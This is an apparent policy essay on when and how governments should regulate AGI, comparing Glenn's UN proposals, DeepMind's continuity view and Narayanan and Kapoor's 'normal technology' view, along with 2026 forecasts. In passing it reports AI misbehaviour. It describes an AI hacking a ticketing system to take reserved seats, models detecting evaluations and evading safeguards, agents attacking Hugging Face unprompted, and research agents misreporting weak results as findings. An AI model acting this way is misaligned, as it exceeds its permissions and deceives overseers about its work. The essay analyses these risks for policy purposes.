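Glenn also wants national parliaments to start work on licensing. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025), a set of slides from November 2025, gives a three-year timetable for the whole programme.

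The UN has so far taken a different approach. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in general, with Bengio as one of its two chairs. According to UN News (2026), the panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, drew attention to countries' uneven adoption of AI and to the concentration of computing power, with 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. The panel has no working group on AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026) quotes Bengio as regretting this and explaining that most members worry more about current harms and inequality, although one group does cover misalignment.

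The weakest point in Glenn's case is the border between narrow and general AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, an earlier paper Glenn wrote for the UN, described narrow AI as software with "a single specific purpose". ChatGPT did not fit that description even then, so Glenn placed it in a grey area between the two classes. AI agents joined it in 2025, and the grey area now holds most of the AI that governments worry about. Respondents to the Millennium Project's questions also had doubts about the border. Only 49% gave a score of 9 or 10 to keeping AGI governance clearly distinct from the governance of narrow AI. A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI came last of the five models, with 41% rating it effective.

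In slides from May 2026, Glenn divided AGI into stages. "Early" AGI equals or surpasses people at diverse cognitive tasks, and Glenn notes that some say it has arrived. "Mid" AGI, which could be two to five years away, rewrites its own code and might be impossible to turn off. "Later" AGI is moving toward superintelligence. These stages are a sensible response to the models of 2026, but "early" AGI would not have met the Millennium Project's 2024 definition, which required an AGI to edit its own code. Dividing AGI into stages also makes it harder to justify starting the rules at a particular stage.

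Glenn is also only partly right that existing law leaves AGI out, because any AGI sold in Europe would be a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act. The 2025 report itself suggests a gradual process. It describes a general expectation that improvements in current AI will lead to AGI, partly because researchers increasingly use the strongest models to advance AI research (UNCPGA, 2025). The comparison of AGI to a teenager also implies continuity, since a teenager is the same person the parents have been raising for thirteen years.

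### A continuation of present models

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published its approach to AGI safety in April 2025. A summary for general readers, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), says that AGI could arrive within the coming years and presents preparations for it as an extension of work on current models.

In one of their examples, someone asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and it hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already reserved. This is misalignment on a small scale, and engineers can study it long before anyone lets a similar system manage a hospital. In another, people already use generative AI to spread false information, and learning how to limit this may help with a later system that could shift public opinion on a larger scale. DeepMind tests its current Gemini models for dangerous capabilities,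 such as helping with cyberattacks, under a policy called the Frontier Safety Framework.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the full DeepMind paper, gives the technical basis. It assumes *approximate continuity*, meaning that AI's general capabilities will improve without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power, research effort and data that developers put in. It makes no such assumption about progress over calendar time.

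Suppose a model's score on a broad test rises by 5 points each time its developer doubles those inputs. If the inputs double once a year, the score rises by 5 points a year. If AI systems take over much of the research and the inputs double every month, it rises by 60 points a year. Progress plotted against inputs is equally smooth in both cases, so DeepMind's assumption holds in both. But a regulator who inspects once a year would find a modestly improved system in the slow case and a far more capable one in the fast case.

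If the assumption is right, developers can test their safety methods on each new model and correct mistakes as they go. The methods only have to work on a system somewhat stronger than the last, not on an arbitrarily powerful one. For a government, the natural institution is a body that tests frontier models now and imposes heavier duties as their abilities grow, without having to decide whether a particular model is AGI. It should schedule its tests by inputs rather than by date, for example after every large increase in the computing power used for training.

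The approach is weakest where it relies on small failures as warnings of large ones. A burglar learning a six-digit code one digit at a time can't open the safe until he has the last digit. Similarly, an AI system's ability to break into networks could grow steadily while the damage it can do jumps. Testing also works only if a system behaves the same way during tests as it will afterwards. DeepMind studies the risk that a system will detect a conflict between its goals and its instructions and deliberately get around its safeguards. Glenn cites a finding that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 often detected when researchers were evaluating its alignment.

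DeepMind's researchers anticipate part of this. They say that even continuous progress requires foresight, and that less predictable improvements call for wider safety margins. But the developer decides how wide, and DeepMind has an obvious interest in a theory under which it can keep building while it tests. A public testing body with the power to delay a release would reduce this problem.

### No step at all

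Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both approaches prepare for an event that will not happen. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* therefore lists their position separately from the "mirage" view that much of the excitement about AI is hype.

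Their argument depends on separating three processes:

- *Invention* is the development of new methods and more capable models, such as large language models.
- *Application*, which they call innovation, is the development of products that use those models, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- *Diffusion* is the spread of those products through society, as people and organisations change how they work.

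Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even when invention is very fast, a technology affects most people only through application and diffusion, which have their own speed limits. Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners who installed them saw few gains until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

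Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does little to identify undiagnosed patients. After a few failures like this, hospitals are slow to trust new tools. Even where errors do little harm, people can use AI less than the number of users suggests. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

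In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb made a good milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and it changed the world at once. In their view, AGI would have neither property. They find the definition in OpenAI's charter useful as a description of the world but impossible to test in a laboratory. Whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They conclude that observers could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement that it has built AGI is "not an actionable event".

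They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, from power, which is what people allow it to affect. A model may be very good at planning bank transfers without having access to any account. On this view, people lose control only if they hand over power carelessly, and no level of capability makes that inevitable.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor favour what they call *resilience* over restrictions on development. If AI does most of its harm when people use it, defences are best placed near the point of use. Their example is an email designed to trick an employee into revealing a password. The model that writes it cannot distinguish a marketer from a criminal, so training the model to refuse will either block honest users or fail. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training work whoever wrote the email. In the same way, a laboratory that checks orders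 for synthetic DNA protects against terrorists whether or not they use AI.

They oppose *nonproliferation*, their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on publishing them. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and training gets cheaper every year, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. If nonproliferation worked, a few companies would control the models on which everyone else's software depended, and a flaw in one model would affect all the software built on it. If the policy then failed, for example because a model was stolen, a country that had relied on it would have few other defences.

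Narayanan and Kapoor list some resilience policies that would be worth having on any view of AI: early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. They admit that others, such as encouraging companies to release their models openly, would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing these policies, but cautiously and while staying ready to change course.

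In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan consider when governments should go further. The paper treats a measure as more "extraordinary", and in need of stronger justification, if it rests on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking. The Sanders–Casar bill would meet the first two conditions, because it would ban systems for what they might do and restrict developers to prevent harm that others might also cause. It would not meet the third, because Congress can debate and reject it. The paper places voluntary pre-release testing, like the testing Trump's executive order set up in June 2026, at the mild end of the scale.

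The weakest point of their theory is that the speed limits do not apply to everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal with a new hacking tool needs no staff training or regulatory approval. Their reason for confidence about jobs therefore does not extend to misuse, where they rely on a separate claim that defenders can benefit from AI at least as much as attackers. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, makes a broader objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits.

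AI companies are a harder case for the theory than criminals. A company that uses its latest model to help build the next one is the inventor, the product maker and the customer at once, so it has strong reasons to adopt the tool quickly and doesn't need to persuade anyone outside. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, as it has for years, slowed by computing costs and the difficulty of collecting real-world data. But they accept that they could be wrong, and they want early warning of recursive self-improvement.

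### The day an AGI regulator should have opened

If AGI is a separate kind of AI, its regulator has to be open before the first AGI is built, so that the developer can get a licence. If Brockman was right about GPT-6 Astra, the regulator had to be open by 2 September 2026. Glenn thought that a treaty and a system to enforce it might take ten, twenty or more years. Even if they took only ten, negotiations would have had to start in September 2016, when few governments would have taken part. That was six months after a DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at Go.

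Glenn's stages give more time. If the dangerous kind of AGI arrives between 2028 and 2031, ten years of negotiation should have begun between 2018 and 2021. His three-year timetable would finish in late 2028, within the period when he thinks such a system could appear. The rule "before AGI" gives a date only when combined with a forecast, so people who disagree about the forecast will disagree about the date.

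If AGI is a continuation of present models, no particular day matters so much. A regulator of frontier models should open once they are general enough to be worth testing, start with light duties and add to them. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 would have been a reasonable time to open. Opening a year too early would have meant some unnecessary salaries and paperwork. A year's delay would have done little harm if models were improving slowly, but possibly a great deal if AI was speeding up its own development.

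If there is no distinct step from generative AI to AGI, governments should not create an AGI regulator. On this view, the agencies that already approve medicines and aircraft should judge AI by what it does in a clinic or a cockpit. But someone would still have to run the early-warning system that Narayanan and Kapoor want for recursive self-improvement, and it would have to be working before that process took off.

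The three sides come close to agreeing on this one office. Glenn's observatory would track research and warn governments, and DeepMind's researchers want safety plans that respond to early signs of acceleration. An office that measured the share of AI research done by AI would serve all three sides, and it would not need a definition of AGI. Its opening date is also easier to set. The leading American laboratories had begun automating large parts of their research by February 2026, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, so the office should have opened before then.

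### What the events of 2026 support

That February essay appeared in Dean Ball's newsletter. Ball, who had objected to a statutory ban on superintelligence, expected each leading laboratory's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI making up nearly all of it. In July, OpenAI advertised that a model called GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

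The most careful test of whether AI can do the more creative part of research gave a discouraging result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing for experiments. Each agent had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

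The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, which are clear rejections. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and reported weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats. In both projects, they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

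Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own methods. Kapoor and Narayanan are among the many people who ran the study, and its result fits their theory, although the team published its reviews so that others can judge. The models tested have already been overtaken by GPT-6 Astra, which came out the following month. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that agents had beaten human experts at research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as making a small language model train faster.

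AI could speed up research considerably even if it could do only the engineering. Suppose engineering takes 60% of the time on a typical project and agents do it ten times as fast. The project then takes 46% as long, so the laboratory works slightly more than twice as fast. However fast agents do the engineering, the remaining 40% of the work keeps the overall speedup below two and a half times. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite this limit as the kind of bottleneck they predicted. But even a doubling would matter seriously to regulators who inspect on a fixed schedule, and the limit rises once agents get better at choosing experiments.

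The year's other events mostly fit the view that AGI is a continuation of present models. Brockman came close to summarising this view when he left open which model had begun the AGI era. Astra was better than its predecessors at many tasks but not obviously different in kind. The July break-in at Hugging Face was less encouraging, because a test meant to reveal dangers safely had caused one, and testing each model before trusting the next is a good plan only if the tests are secure.

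Glenn can cite the same incident as support, since no user had told the agents to attack anybody. It shows that AI can cause the kind of harm he associates with AGI, but the agents involved were like those he had placed in the grey area below AGI. Rules that took effect only once an AGI had been certified would not have covered it.

Events in 2026 have fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better on jobs than on hacking. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose criticism prompted their May essay, agreed with them that AI was affecting employment slowly. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Brockman's announcement in September also had none of the immediate practical effects that people once expected of AGI.

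On hacking, Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that defenders had already coped with software that finds flaws far better than people do. They cited fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. But someone still has to turn a crash into an attack, and Astra, which has a "critical" cybersecurity rating, may be able to do that too. That possibility makes the comparison less reassuring than it was in May, and it makes protecting hospitals, schools and power grids more urgent. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the US government had done little to protect them. One of the few efforts they cited was a letter in which members of Congress asked for better coordination.

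## How forecasts of AGI are used in policy

When a measure has to be in place before AGI arrives, the forecast date of arrival becomes its deadline. As that date gets closer, legislators have less time for hearings and drafting, and quick, blunt measures such as a pause begin to look better.

In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. That month, after Meta's chief AI officer wrote that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that "it can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Some forecasters present their timelines directly to legislators. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In August, the group had published proposals for pacing American AI development.

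A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 can be used to argue for building faster, by people who expect a rival to reach it then, or for stopping, by people who fear losing control of it. According to *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal, Vice President JD Vance alluded to the scenario *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview about the AI race with China.

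### What a usable forecast contains

The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that many expert forecasters are too vague for anyone to hold them to account. His remedy, which Harford (2026) describes in *The problem with P(doom)*, is to tie a forecast to something measurable and set a deadline, and "AGI is a few years away" does neither. A legislator also needs to know how likely the forecaster thinks the event is and what the forecaster assumes governments will do in the meantime.

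Readers can easily remember the date in a forecast and overlook the probability attached to it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% during 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. The most likely year is then 2027, but there is an 80% chance that it will end without AGI, and the median is the end of 2030.

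A forecast can also appear wrong because policymakers acted on it. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If a minister cites them to justify a slowdown and succeeds, that assumption will no longer hold. The predicted date will pass without AGI, and critics will be able to say that the alarm was groundless.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of researchers that critics of AGI policy could cite, as part of a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable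 balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) argued that policymakers act as if it were for two reasons. AI companies need investment, which depends heavily on the promise of AGI, and politicians facing problems with no quick solution are eager to believe that promise. The public then bears the consequences of this mistake. One of his examples is the use of ever more energy in the hope that AGI will work out how to solve the climate crisis, which makes the expected arrival of AGI an excuse for putting off other decisions.

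Salvaggio is right about the incentives, but the survey does not support his title, because its question was whether scaling would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2027 would have answered "very unlikely", as would one who thought AGI impossible. A researcher who expected scaling to succeed in 2060 would have answered "likely". The 76% therefore does not show how many respondents thought AGI was near.

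The survey also predates GPT-5, and AI companies have since replaced their leading models several times. They did this partly by extending methods already in use in early 2025, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. It isn't clear how much of that counts as "scaling up", so even the arrival of AGI might not settle whether the 76% were right.

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the team's survey a year before.

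### METR's estimate of acceleration

By late 2026, several well-known forecasters had much shorter timelines, and some relied heavily on one piece of evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and examining internal data, including results from unreleased models.

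METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's score on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

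The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two other limits that METR acknowledged: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster. The first limit is important because the agents that wrote poor research papers for Kirgis and colleagues had no trouble with the engineering. Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

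Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves legislators to act on a number whose basis they can't examine. McCandlish also pointed out that most research happens inside the leading laboratories, so outsiders struggle to tell how fast it is going; surveys of academics already had this weakness.

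### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted two milestones, both on the assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown:

- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world working without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen during 2027.
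- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They put the chance of this before 2028 at 35–65%.

Neither milestone is quite AGI. The first is narrower, because a superhuman AI researcher could still be unable to do accountancy. The second is stricter than AGI, so AGI, a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, should arrive no later than the second milestone.

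The forecast depends heavily on where the true speedup falls within METR's range. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.24 times as fast, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected for this year, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

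Even the most aggressive version of the group's model, from August, gave less than a 4% chance of acceleration reaching METR's estimate of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched that estimate, and by extending several recent trends. Their resulting dates for a superhuman AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly, warning of possible errors, and could not establish why the model had failed. They deserve credit for explaining this, but the model's recent failure is a reason to put less trust in its forecasts for next year.

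Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Sentinel, a forecasting group, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). The Japanese edition of HeadTopics (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who formerly headed safety at the US government's AI testing body and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Christiano cited METR's estimate and hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems, so his forecast is not independent of the AI Futures Project's.

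In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

Press coverage also lost some details of the forecasts. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project had pulled its timeline forward by five months. The group had written that the acceleration was five months ahead of the acceleration in *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had moved by about three years, from roughly 2030 to 2027.

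### A law begun today

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, about four years and three months later. At that pace, a law proposed in December 2026 would take effect in March 2031. The forecasts differ widely on how likely AGI, or something close to it, is to arrive before then.

| Forecast | What it concerns | Chance of its happening before March 2031 |
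|---|---|---|
| AAAI, March 2025 | Whether scaling up current approaches will yield AGI | None can be worked out, because the question had no date |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | About 18%, on a straight line between 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047 |
| Sentinel, before its revision | Superhuman AI in 2031 | Roughly even, if the date is a median |
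| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI in about 2028 | Better than even, if the date is a median |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | At least one in three, the chance within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | At least 35–65%, the chance before 2028 |

An ordinary law has about a four in five chance of being in time for AGI if the 2023 researchers are right, but it will probably be late if Sentinel's new date is right. The last two figures are minimums, because including the years from 2028 to early 2031 can only increase them.

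The AI Act may be a slow example, because the rules for general-purpose models were added late. Those rules applied two years and two months after the European Parliament's version of June 2023. At that pace, a law begun today would apply from February 2029, before Sentinel's old date but after its new one. Even a law that took one year would not come into force until December 2027, by which time the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. This is why Lifland and colleagues ask for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards.

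### Whether an early rule would be the right rule

An early rule is of little use if it doesn't fit the AI that is later developed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released, but the draft did not fit the models that followed. Proposing it early still helped, because negotiators could add the missing rules to a bill already under negotiation.

A government deciding whether to wait therefore has to weigh the chance that a law will be in place before AGI against the chance that its rules will be suitable. Suppose a law begun now has a 40% chance of arriving before AGI, and one begun in two years has a 20% chance. If the early law has a 30% chance of containing suitable rules and the later one has a 50% chance, starting now gives a 12% chance of a law that is both timely and suitable, compared with 10% for waiting. If the early law has only a 20% chance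 of being suitable, the combined chance falls to 8% and waiting is better. AGI forecasters estimate the chance that a law will arrive in time, but not the chance that its rules will be suitable. Starting early is more likely to succeed if officials can easily amend the law, since they can correct the rules later.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and the Sanders–Casar bill's pause uses the same threshold. But METR found that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If AI finds better ways to train models, a model below the threshold could become as capable as one that was well above it a few years earlier. A legislator who rushed through a compute threshold because of METR's estimate would be relying on a measure that METR's own report gives reason to doubt.

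Zvi has a useful test for plans. A plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

### When forecasts turn out wrong

Some famous forecasts were much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September and judged four wrong. Hinton wrongly predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Following such forecasts can do damage. A country that had stopped training radiologists on Hinton's advice would have run short of them and could not have replaced them quickly, because their training takes years.

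Over the past year and a half, though, forecasters more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18. Todd has some interest in this result because he had also forecast fast progress, but he says that he too underestimated it.

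The two scorecards conflict less than they seem to, because the Ledger judges a forecast at its deadline and Todd looks at how far off it was. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which the Ledger marks as wrong. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). For someone planning a four-year law, a forecast that comes true a few months late is close to correct. Policymakers who followed Salvaggio's advice to distrust the industry's promises would therefore have misjudged the speed of progress over this period, though they still had good reason to distrust what the companies proposed to do about it.

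Acting too slowly is also risky. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project expected superintelligence in about 2034. A government that took this as its deadline and allowed four years and three months, as for the AI Act, could have waited until 2029 to begin. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After the November update, a start in 2029 would probably be too late.

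Both kinds of error damage credibility. Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, recounts how two White House advisers responded after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. David Sacks declared that the doomsayers had been wrong, and Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. Little more than a year later, OpenAI's president was talking of an "AGI era", and the advisers' confidence looked as premature as the predictions they had mocked. The AI Futures Project has a harder time with the public because it revises its dates openly. A group that moves its forecast back in January and forward in November may be following the evidence closely, but a senator who hears only the headlines may think it is guessing.

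Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance before the events of this autumn. If powerful AI does not arrive by then, people may also discount the company's warnings about acceleration, even though the two claims are separate.

Forecasts of harm could help, because some of them resolve sooner. Tetlock is involved in a project that uses AI systems to forecast the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, starting with a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Harford reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%. If top-expert-dominating AI has even a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, that forecast implies a less than 1.5% chance that such AI, once built, would cause a disaster on that scale by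 2030. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. A takeover need not kill a billion people, but the gap between these estimates is still very large, and a better forecast of when AGI will arrive would not close it.

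## The precautionary argument, premise by premise

Estimates of the chance that advanced AI ends in disaster range from under 1.5% to about 50%, and governments will have to decide what to do before anyone knows which is right. The precautionary argument is that they should act anyway. Campaigners, employees and company leaders have made versions of it since 2023, and their proposals range from a two-week wait between models to a permanent ban.

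### Two versions of the principle

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, a government that faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This weak form of the principle removes one excuse for inaction, but a government can still refuse a measure because it costs too much or would not work.

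A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up the strong form of the precautionary principle in Wisconsin in 1998. Their *Wingspread Statement* covers any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", whether or not the harm is serious, and does not require precautions to be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry out the activity.

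Suppose a few studies suggest that a new pesticide kills bees, and others find no such effect. Under the weak form, a minister cannot cite the disagreement as a reason to reject a cheap measure, such as a ban on spraying next to hives. Under the strong form, nobody may spray the pesticide until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe.

Applied to AGI, the argument has four premises:

1. AGI could cause severe and irreversible harm.
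2. Researchers will not settle how likely that harm is before it becomes possible.
3. Delaying or restricting development would make the harm less likely.
4. The cost of doing so is acceptable.

People who want developers to report incidents, admit inspectors or slow down need only the weak form of the argument, but they have to defend all four premises. Those who want a ban until someone proves superintelligence safe need the strong form, which lets them say much less about whether a restriction would work and what its downsides would be.

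The strong form has a precedent in medicine, where regulators already make manufacturers prove that a drug is safe and effective. But drug companies know they can do this through clinical trials of a familiar design. Nobody has designed a trial that would show a superintelligence to be safe, so the same demand would in practice ban it for an unknown length of time.

### The public statements

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the well-known open letters on 22 March 2023. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, which comes close to the strong form. They asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but no leading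 laboratory paused.

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, a single sentence released in May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed it. They could do so without changing their plans because the statement says only that the harm is possible and deserves attention, and doesn't mention delay or its downsides.

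In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This adds a second requirement to the strong form of the precautionary argument, since even convincing proof of safety would not be enough without public support.

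The employees' statement of July 2026 returned to the weak form of the argument. The signatories urged the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explained that they wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. Someone who thought a slowdown premature could still sign. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

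Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the time to slow down had come. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and an incident at OpenAI had shown what badly behaved agents could do together. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

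- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
- *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law may forbid some of these agreements.
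- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express. Others, including Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether a company leader should set the pace at all. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that both Trump and Chinese state media rejected the idea.

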